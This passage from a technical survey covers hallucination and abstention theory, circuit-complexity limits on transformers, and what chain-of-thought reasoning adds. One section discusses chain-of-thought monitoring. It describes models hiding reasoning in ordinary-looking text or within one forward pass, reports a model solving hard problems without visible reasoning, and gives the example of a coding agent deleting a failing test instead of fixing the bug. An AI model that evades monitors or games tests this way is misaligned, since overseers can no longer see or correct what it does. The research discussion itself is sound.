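The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

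This is good evidence that accuracy scores favor guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason models guess, because the experiment did not involve training models under different scoring rules. When the instructions stated a penalty of three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This suggests that models also guess because they overestimate their chances of being right.

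### Learning when to abstain

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried to train that judgment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), using Qwen3-14B, a small open model, without search. They compared two methods. One used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The system shows the answer only if that estimate exceeds a threshold, set at 65% or 85% in the main tests.

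On the TriviaQA question set, the selector did clearly better than a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The selector answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong, while the filter answered 20.2% and got 23.0% wrong. Out of 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers either way. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain within the small training budget.

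The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. It still beat the filter, but scored lower on average than a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had fitted its confidence estimates on TriviaQA and did not refit them for NQ-Open. A selector that works well on one kind of question can thus be overconfident on another.

Search reduces how often a model must choose between guessing and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search lowered hallucination rates, but they note that some questions have no findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. When a search fails, the model still has to choose, and a test that counts only right answers still rewards guessing.

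### Saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration alone is not enough to avoid hallucination. They say that a model innovates if it gives nonzero probability to a statement absent from its training data. They assume that the training data are true, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They then prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates.

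The proof starts with one unseen statement that the model might produce. At most K statements are true, and each of the |U| unseen statements is equally likely to be among them, so the chance that this one is true is at most K/|U|. That chance is tiny if falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A similar calculation shows that, with high probability, nearly all of the model's new output is false. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps saying new things, so in this framework a designer can eliminate hallucination only by stopping the model from saying anything new.

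The results depend on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also use it, but only for arbitrary facts. Das and Srivastava suggest that the statements could be all texts that fit in a context window, but the assumption is plainly false for those. For example, a model that has learned addition can correctly add two numbers that no one has added before. They show that the results survive, in weaker form, if some unseen statements are more likely than others by a limited factor. For arithmetic, though, that factor would be enormous, because a true sum is certain and a false one is impossible.

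Das and Srivastava's experiment doesn't settle the matter. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous few, on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated sentences that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, so the test measured whether the output made sense, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also point out that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Feedback gives the model evidence about which new statements are true, which the proof assumes it doesn't have.

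### Validity against breadth

Other work shows that a program can keep producing new and correct output if the possibilities have some structure. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list that may itself be infinite. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, and the program must respond with new strings from the same language. It is never told whether its answers were right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can always reach a point after which all its answers are valid, even though it may never be able to tell which language the opponent picked.

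The program may achieve this by producing only safe outputs. Suppose the possible languages are "all whole numbers" and, for each n, "all even numbers plus the first n odd numbers". Even numbers belong to every language on the list, so a program that produces only those never makes a mistake. A program that also produces unseen odd numbers risks making one, because however many odd numbers it has seen, the language may contain no others.

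Researchers call this a conflict between validity (producing only correct outputs) and breadth (in its strict form, being able to produce every correct output). Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that the conflict is unavoidable whenever a program can't identify the language from examples alone. Their theorem covers generators for which another program can determine whether a given string is a possible output. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently found similar limits in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth in the earlier work.

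A designer can keep validity by giving up part of the breadth. In the number game, the even numbers are at least half of any language on the list, so the cautious program misses at most half of the language. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) proves more generally that a program can be valid from some point on and still cover a positive fraction of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) addresses how large that fraction can be, which is still a research question.

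The other option is to give up validity. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every error rate, there is a list of languages that a program can handle at that rate but no lower. The same holds for each combination of error rate and breadth.

Designers can also change the number game by providing more than correct examples. If the program could query whether particular numbers belong to the language, it could guess that every number does until it found an odd number that does not. It could then check the smaller odd numbers to find exactly where the language ends. Human ratings, software tests and fact-checks give real models this kind of information, which the strict theorems exclude.

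The loss of breadth is also less serious for a model that answers questions than for one that must produce every true statement. A user who asks for the capital of France needs only one valid answer. The loss matters for rare facts, where a cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

### Four properties that conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a broader claim, that no language model can have four desirable properties at once when a question requires it to combine knowledge. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with its own knowledge. The properties are:

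- **Truthfulness:** each part does best by reporting what it knows.
- **Information conservation:** the parts' contributions, counted as positive or negative, add up to zero.
- **Knowledge revelation:** every part with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- **Optimality:** the response is the best one that the available knowledge allows.

One proof uses a result from auction theory about the payments needed to make bidders honest. Under the payment rule that Karpowicz adopts, no payment is negative, and some are positive when several parts have useful knowledge, so the total cannot be zero. Another proof concerns a model that averages the probabilities given by its parts. The proof scores each part and the average by how well they predicted the answer, using a rule such as the logarithm of the probability. Because the logarithm is concave, the average scores higher than the mean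 of the parts' scores when the parts disagree, so the contributions again do not add up to zero.

The gap in the second proof doesn't imply that the model's answer is false. Suppose two equally weighted parts of a model assign probabilities of 90% and 60% to the correct answer. The average is 75%, so a system that picks the most likely answer responds correctly. But the logarithm of 75% is about 0.02 higher than the average of the logarithms of 90% and 60%, so the model violates information conservation even though its answer is correct.

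A designer can also give up information conservation without losing anything that users value. Another theorem in the paper considers parts that have separate knowledge and whose contributions cannot be negative. If those contributions add up to zero, each of them is zero, and the response contains no more information than the model would have given without any of the parts.

Karpowicz illustrates the conflict with a question about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one side wanted a trade agreement, but not about how they ended. It could invent an agreement, refuse to answer, or report the information it has and state that it lacks the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that the last answer is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it "may appear irritating and unsatisfying".

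## What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

The theorems about hallucination mostly concern facts a model lacks. A model can also fail when its prompt contains everything it needs, because the answer requires more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. Researchers have proved limits of this kind by comparing transformers with circuits, and by counting the bits a layer can carry from one part of a prompt to another.

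### Why depth matters

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists at the same time. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and averages their contents, weighted by the scores. A small network then processes each token's result separately. The update to one token cannot use the results that the same layer is computing for other tokens, because those only become available in the next layer. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 rounds in which to pass results along, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million.

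This design makes training fast because the hardware can process every token of a text at once. But it is poorly suited to tasks like tracking a ball under shuffled cups, because each step depends on the one before.

Complexity theorists study this trade-off with circuits, which are networks of simple gates with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth measures running time if each gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of a single length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

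The class TC0 consists of the problems that a family of circuits can solve when the depth stays fixed, the size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, and the gates can count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare that count with a threshold. For instance, a gate might output 1 if at least 40 of its 100 inputs are 1. These circuits can sort a list, add thousands of numbers, or multiply two very long ones.

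### Transformers as shallow circuits

Michael Hahn started this line of work in 2020 with *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring token, cannot tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s or whether its brackets match. The result depends heavily on hard attention. Real heads average over many tokens, and Chen, Peng and Wu point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that two-layer transformers with such heads can solve both problems.

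Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit that also covers attention heads that average. The theorem applies to transformers whose numbers each have at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. That is enough to store any token's position, which takes 20 bits in a prompt of a million tokens. They showed that TC0 circuits can compute anything such a transformer computes.

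The proof replaces each part of a layer with a circuit. The small network that processes a single token reads only c·log n bits, for some constant c, so it has at most 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit of polynomial size can store the answer for each input and look up the right one in fixed depth. An attention head adds up n numbers, which counting gates can also do in fixed depth. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

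Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program with very little memory can generate the circuit for every input length. If a family of circuits didn't have to come from a single program, each circuit could have the right answers for its input length built in, and the family could even solve some undecidable problems.

More precise arithmetic doesn't remove the limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to levels of precision that "go far beyond what is practical to compute with". Real models are well within that range, because they store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits however long the prompt is. But the theorem no longer applies once a model reads back its own output, and other theorems show how much this chain of thought can add.

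### What rests on a conjecture

To conclude that a transformer must fail at a particular task, one also has to know that the task lies outside TC0, and nobody can prove this for most tasks of interest.

Most complexity theorists believe that the class NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but no one has proved it. NC1 consists of the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. Going from a thousand inputs to a million roughly doubles the allowed depth. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a small circuit of two-input gates can replace each counting gate.

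The best lower bounds for fixed-depth counting circuits are far too weak to have consequences for transformers. As Chen and colleagues explain, these bounds show only that some problems need slightly more than n wires, and simulating a single attention layer already takes about n² wires.

Impossibility results for harder problems can rest on a safer conjecture. One example is Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a log-precision transformer cannot solve it exactly for inputs of every length unless TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which hardly anyone expects.

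### Tracking five objects

The standard example for the NC1 conjecture is a version of the cup game. Objects A to E start in positions 1 to 5. Swapping the objects in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5 changes the order from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE and finally BCDEA. Applying the swaps one at a time takes n steps for n swaps.

The job goes faster with helpers. One helper combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, which moves position 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, while another combines the last two, which move 3 to 5, 4 to 3 and 5 to 4. Joining the two results sends position 1 to 3 and then to 5, so A ends up in position 5. This takes two rounds instead of four steps. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20, because each round halves the number of rearrangements left. A small table is enough for each combination, because five objects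 have only 120 possible orders.

The pairing method shows that the problem is in NC1. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that it is also among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that if fixed-depth counting circuits could solve it for every n, they could solve everything in that class. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will give a wrong answer for some long sequences of swaps. Fixed-depth counting circuits can solve the problem for four objects, because their rearrangements have a simpler structure.

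The conclusion changes if the number of layers can grow with n, even slowly. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds the pairing method into a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The construction works for any task that requires only a fixed number of memory states. With it, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. Every four additional layers double the length the model can handle. Making the layers wider helps much less. If the conjecture is true, a model of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in n.

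The construction shows that suitable weights exist, and the researchers also tested whether training finds them. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences in which each item was a rearrangement of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each size tracked with at least 95% accuracy. The fitted line was d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the length of that sequence. By this fit, a model with six layers tracks about 23 rearrangements and one with 24 layers tracks about 310. Doubling the length took roughly five more layers, close to the four in the theory. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

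The paper also shows that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, but its construction needs n³ blank tokens in the prompt as working space. By the layer formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion, a limit the paper calls "practically unbounded". The token requirement makes the result less impressive than it looks. For 128 points it is 2.1 million tokens, about twice the input limit of Claude Fable 5, and for 2.1 billion points it is about 10^28.

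### Counting bits instead

Arguments from communication complexity can prove limits without relying on any conjecture. They divide the prompt among several parties, each of which sees only its own part, and count the bits the parties must exchange to reach an answer.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applies communication complexity to function composition, which means using the result of one lookup as the input to another. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each woman's profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

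In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to answer. All three know that the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace sends "Helen". Faye cannot know that Helen is John's mother, so she has to describe all of f. If there are n possible professions, there are n^n possible functions, and telling them apart takes n·log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different functions produce the same message. Those functions give some woman different professions, and if she is John's mother, Xavier cannot know which profession is right.

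A single attention layer is in Xavier's position when it answers at the token "John". Each head's output is a fraction whose top and bottom are sums over all the tokens in the prompt. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers to the top, where d is the size of the head's output, and one number to the bottom. With H heads and p bits per number, that comes to H(d+1)p bits, so one layer must sometimes fail if

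H(d+1)p < n·log₂ n.

When the functions and questions are chosen at random, the probability of a wrong answer is at least the shortfall in bits divided by 3n·log₂ n. This lower bound is never more than one third.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a test model of realistic size, with 28 layers, 16 heads and a width of 2,048. If the heads divide the width evenly, d is 128. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 16 × 129 × 16 = 33,024 bits. The right side exceeds that at about 2,900 people, which is where the limit starts to apply. With 10,000 people, one layer would get at least 25% of random questions wrong. Prompts of these sizes are feasible. At ten tokens a sentence, stating 2,900 mothers and 2,900 professions takes about 58,000 tokens.

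But the model has 28 layers, and two are enough for this question. One layer can fetch "Helen" and the next can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues say their result holds only for a single layer, though they suspect deeper models have a similar weakness.

Chen and colleagues proved that they do, for longer chains of functions. In their task, each of L functions takes the result of the one before it together with part of the question. The prompt describes the last function first. Tokens in a language model can look only at earlier tokens, so the model reads each function before it has seen the functions that determine which entry it will need. A model with L layers then fails whenever

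Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. One extra layer is enough to solve the task, even in a very small model. Hahn had suggested that proofs of this kind would first require a breakthrough in circuit theory. That is true for transformers whose tokens can look both ways, and Chen and colleagues avoided the obstacle by relying on the one-way rule. Two-way transformers can in fact solve the same task with only about log L layers.

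For the test model, Hdp is 16 × 128 × 16, or 2^15. The table shows how long a prompt must be for the inequality to hold in a model with heads of that size.

| Layers | Minimum prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^240, about 10^72 |
| 2 | 2^3,840 |
| 28 | 2^(7.8 × 10^34) |

Even for one layer, the general theorem is far weaker than the bound of Peng and colleagues. It settles a theoretical question by proving that a transformer cannot always make up for a missing layer with a modest increase in width, but it has no bearing on any prompt that anyone will write.

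### Multiplication and logic puzzles

These proofs drew attention partly because they seemed to explain a well-known experiment. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested transformers on tasks that combine many simple steps, such as multiplying multi-digit numbers, choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum, and solving "who owns the zebra?" logic puzzles. The models did poorly, and their accuracy fell quickly as the number of sequential steps increased.

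Peng and colleagues argue that complexity theory goes "a long way towards explaining" these failures. They show that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs only a multiple of log n bits of memory to run. Under standard conjectures, no program with so little memory can evaluate arbitrary circuits. They point out that multiplication amounts to evaluating a circuit.

The argument is weak for multiplication. The conjecture concerns a program that must evaluate any circuit it receives, while multiplication always uses circuits of the same kind. Multiplication is also in TC0, so the theorems don't prevent a transformer from doing it in one pass. When a transformer fails at it, the cause must be training, or too few layers or too little width for the size of the numbers. The argument fits logic puzzles better, because their general version is very probably outside TC0. But the theorem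 applies only above some unknown puzzle size, and a puzzle about five houses may be well below it.

The 2023 scores are out of date. A current model with a code interpreter can multiply long numbers exactly by writing one line of code, and it can pass a logic puzzle to a program designed for such problems. Models have also become much better at working without tools or written steps. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this on mathematics problems. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

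### Must hard reasoning be visible?

Some safety researchers see the limit on depth as an advantage. A transformer can get a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it down as a token, so if a task needs enough steps in sequence, the model has to write some of them out, and people or a monitoring program can read them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend checking this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that the ability to monitor models this way may be fragile, and they ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

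Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified the argument with a measure they call opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can perform between one readable step and the next. Operations that can run in parallel count once, so adding four numbers has a depth of two. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's upper bound.

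These figures are upper bounds because they measure the depth of the obvious circuit for each model. Another circuit might compute the same outputs in far fewer steps, and finding the shallowest one is generally infeasible.

A change of design could easily undo this argument. If a model passed its last layer's numbers straight back to the first layer instead of choosing a token, each hidden step would add another full pass. A thousand such steps would raise the largest Gemma figure to nearly 12 million. If the model could also save these numbers in a lasting memory that people cannot read, and work from them later, its size and prompt length would no longer set any limit.

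Recent measurements are consistent with the 2025 warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One of the changes it found is that models are solving hard problems without visible reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already raised this concern about Astra in September, and that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 warning.

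None of this contradicts the theorems. They imply that a model must write something down once a task needs more sequential steps than a pass provides, but they don't determine how much a model can do within the pass. A pass can include thousands of operations in a row, each with a great deal of parallel work, and better training can make better use of them. A model may learn a shortcut like the pairing method, which reduces a thousand swaps to ten rounds, or it may remember a result that an earlier model had to derive. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) fits this explanation. It found that base models that are better at predicting text also reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes have the same effect.

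The time a student takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of its depth. People work mostly one step at a time, so a problem that takes 40 minutes by hand may be solvable in a few steps by a machine that can try many things at once.

For the same reasons, nobody can use the theorems to calculate which tasks a given model has to reason about in writing. That would require knowing both the depth available in the model and the least depth that the task needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an upper bound on the model's depth. There is no useful lower bound for the task, because nobody has proved that any problem with a polynomial-time solution needs a depth that grows faster than log n. The TC0 theorem doesn't help either, since it implies failure only at some unspecified length. For an 80-layer model that tracks five objects, the 2025 construction shows that some weights work for 262,144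 swaps. Nobody knows whether any weights work for 300 million, and a particular trained model may fail after a few hundred.

Even when a model has to write out intermediate steps, the theorems don't guarantee that people will understand the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that tokens are readable because models learn to write from human text, and they note that a transformer could in principle hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking sentences. In the tests they cite, models that needed chain of thought to solve a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. A harmful decision may also need very little reasoning. A coding agent barely has to plan ahead to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, so it could make that choice within a single pass and leave no sign of it in its chain of thought.

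## What written reasoning, memory and tools add

The limits on a single forward pass no longer apply once a model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. Since 2019, researchers have published theorems showing how much this adds. These positive results prove that suitable weights exist for a task, and it is as easy to read too much into them as into the negative results.

### How a written token adds depth

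Each token the model writes enters the next pass at the first layer, so the early layers can use what the later layers computed. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 80,000 layers in sequence. But each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two school tasks: evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a system of linear equations. To avoid rounding, they used whole numbers modulo a fixed prime. If the classes TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot give the answers directly for problems of every size unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in that size. But if it writes out its working, five layers of fixed width are enough for expressions of any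 length, and four are enough for the equations. For expressions, the model simplifies one operation at a time and copies the rest onto the next line.

Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these tasks and on two standard programming exercises. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on worked solutions learned all four tasks and could also solve problems longer than those in their training data.

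### One state per token

A model can easily track five objects through a series of swaps if it writes the new order after each one, such as BACDE and then BCADE. To produce each token, it needs only the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps at each step, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The model needs no more layers for a million swaps than for ten.

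The difficult part of the proof is finding the right swap to read. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) have the model count the orderings it has written so far and look for the swap with the same number. Because attention heads compute averages, these counts come out as fractions whose denominators change from token to token. A normalization step removes the denominators so that the head can find an exact match.

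Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested the five-object task on shallow transformers. To check whether a written chain helps only by giving the model more to learn from during training, they trained some models to predict all the intermediate orders but did not let them read those predictions back. Only the models that could read back their own steps did the task well. The others mostly scored about 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing one of five objects.

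### How much a given number of tokens adds

Which problems a transformer can solve depends on how the length of its chain of thought grows with n, the length of the prompt. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal, Li and colleagues, and a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. It assumes that each number is stored in a fixed multiple of log n bits, and the type of attention varies by row.

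| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five objects, and some others, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps on an ordinary machine |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
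| Unlimited | Every computable problem |

A chain of logarithmic length adds so little because it has few possible versions. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a prompt of a million tokens allows a chain of 20 tokens, which has only about a million possible versions. A shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it.

For longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The model has no tape, so it has to work out the current square's contents from these records. It adds up the moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was on that square, and retrieves the symbol written then. Suppose the machine writes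 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. It is now on the second square, where it last wrote 0, so it reads 0.

Conversely, roughly t² + n² steps are enough for an ordinary computer to run a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can therefore solve only problems solvable in polynomial time. Together, the two directions show that they solve exactly those problems. If every program needs exponentially many steps to solve a problem, so does a model with a chain of thought.

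Li and colleagues similarly prove that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each giving the value of one gate. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the model's position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position. Because this requires different weights for every circuit and every input length, the theorem does not describe what any single trained model can do.

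### How many steps a task needs

These results show how many tokens are enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how many are necessary for transformers with hard attention, in which each head reads a single token. Their proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

For the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s, the proof fixes some of the bits so that the attention heads focus on those positions. Each token's computation then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the string, also fixing the bits its tokens depend on determines every token in the chain, including the answer, while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the correct answer, so the model must be wrong for some string. The chain therefore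 has to grow in proportion to the string's length.

Amiri and colleagues found that, for tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, a hard-attention transformer either needs no chain of thought or needs one that grows at least in proportion to the input's length. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps requires the long chain, so writing out their order after each swap is the best possible method, up to a constant factor.

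That factor can still be large. With the 2025 construction that combines swaps in pairs, a 32-layer model can combine 64 swaps in one pass, so in principle it would need to write down the order only once every 64 swaps. A million swaps would then take about 16,000 tokens.

Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers also needs a chain of thought whose length grows at least in proportion to N. The school method takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues give a method that takes about N·log N. For 1,000-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 steps instead of a million.

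These bounds do not apply to heads that average over many tokens, because two layers of such heads can in principle do the even-or-odd task without a chain. Yet trained transformers usually fail at it on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute the failure to the task's sensitivity to every bit. Weights that solve it without a chain stop working after tiny changes, so training rarely settles on them. In their experiments, on strings of up to 500 bits, models succeeded if they wrote at least every third intermediate result and did worse with shorter chains. It is still unknown whether models with averaging heads can learn to use much shorter chains.

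### Blank tokens and loops

A model can also produce filler, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The dots give it more positions to compute in, but they pass no results from the last layer back to the first. With a polynomial number of dots, a transformer still solves only problems in TC0. Amiri and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of dots is enough for a hard-attention transformer to decide whether a string has an even number of 1s, although a chain of thought as long as the string is enough.

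A model can also run the same layers several times before choosing a token. This loop carries forward the full lists of numbers at every position, while a chain of thought carries forward one token at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarizes earlier proofs that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain can do in the same number of steps, and strictly more when the number of steps is logarithmic. In the five-object task, for example, each pass through the loop can carry out one round of the pairing method, so 20 passes are enough for a million swaps. However, people can no longer read the intermediate steps.

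### Turing-completeness

In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, with no limit on the number of tokens it writes. Their transformer used hard attention and unlimited numerical precision, and they pointed out that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing-complete. Later proofs assume less, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite one from 2026 for softmax attention, the type that real models use, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

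All these proofs also assume that the model can look back at everything it has written. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a real model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Like any program with limited memory, it must repeat itself if it runs long enough and always picks the most likely token.

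Being a finite automaton is a weak limit in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a window of a million tokens has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is finite. The practical constraint is that the notes a task needs must fit in the window.

An external file lets a model track objects through more swaps than fit in one reply. If writing the objects' order after each swap takes one token, Claude Fable 5's output limit allows at most 128,000 swaps in a single reply. But the model needs only the latest order to continue, so a system can save that order in a file, clear the context window, load the next batch of swaps and carry on for as long as there are swaps. Multiplying very long numbers takes more storage because the notes grow with the numbers, and the model must also find the right part of the notes at each step.

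### What the researchers simulated

Schuurmans gave such a memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without retraining it. A short Python program fetched a prompt from a store of named values, sent it to the model, and used simple pattern matching to turn the reply into updates to the store. The prompts made the model follow the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

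Each step of this machine depends only on the current state and the symbol on the current square, so the proof only had to cover 30 combinations. Two of them share a prompt, because in one state the machine does the same thing whatever it reads. Schuurmans tried all 29 prompts, and the model replied correctly to each. The model was set to always choose its most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. It follows by induction that the system runs the machine correctly for any number of steps.

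Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate store and the pattern matching. They found a single system prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied each of 2,027 rules that together simulate the same universal machine. They conclude that the model, run this way, "is a general purpose computer".

The method modifies decoding. A model ordinarily reads the end of a text and adds the next token there. In this system, the model reads two symbols at the start of a long string and writes its output at the far end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. The string therefore works as a queue, and the model eventually reads the symbols it wrote earlier. Some rules require the model to output two symbols instead of one. Without those rules, the string could never grow, and the system could run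 only computations that fit in the space of the original input.

Ordinary software still has to store the string and move the window, so the string serves as external memory. This setup is also very slow. If the string has n symbols, moving the machine's head one square to the right takes n(n−1)² + n + 1 iterations, or about a billion for 1,000 symbols. At 100 iterations per second, that single step would take almost four months.

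### Why universality is cheap

A code interpreter gives a system the same power without special prompts or a queue, because Python is Turing-complete and the model can write programs and have them run. To track a million swaps, the model can write a loop of a few lines, which the interpreter runs in about a second.

Turing-completeness reveals little about a model. A program that only passed the user's code to Python would be Turing-complete. A table with 29 rows could replace the language model in the 2023 system, and one with 2,027 rows could replace it in the 2024 system. Both systems would still be Turing-complete, because a few fixed rules are enough once a system has a loop and unlimited memory. These theorems do not address the practical question of whether a model can work out which program to run.

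Turing-completeness does not by itself mean that a language model can do whatever a computer can, because several other conditions must also hold. One is that training finds the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their constructions do not directly imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The constructions also include features that standard models lack, such as heads that ignore the current token and a modified normalization step. The experiments by Feng and colleagues are encouraging, but their models learned from many correct worked solutions, which are not available for unsolved problems.

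The simulations also require every step to be exactly right. One wrong order in the five-object chain makes the later ones wrong too, unless the model notices and corrects it. Schuurmans describes the 2023 model's behavior as brittle. Some models Schuurmans considered could not do the task, and the prompts had to avoid "if-then-else" instructions because the model did not follow them reliably. Newer models follow such instructions much better, but that does not show that they can carry out long tasks without error, as the proof requires.

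The model also needs enough time to write out its reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² written steps are enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, where n is the length of the network's description in tokens. For a description of 10,000 tokens, that is on the order of 100 million steps, which would take more than 11 days at 100 tokens per second. A conventional program can do the same search in a fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is "likely intractable in practice".

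### When written reasoning helps

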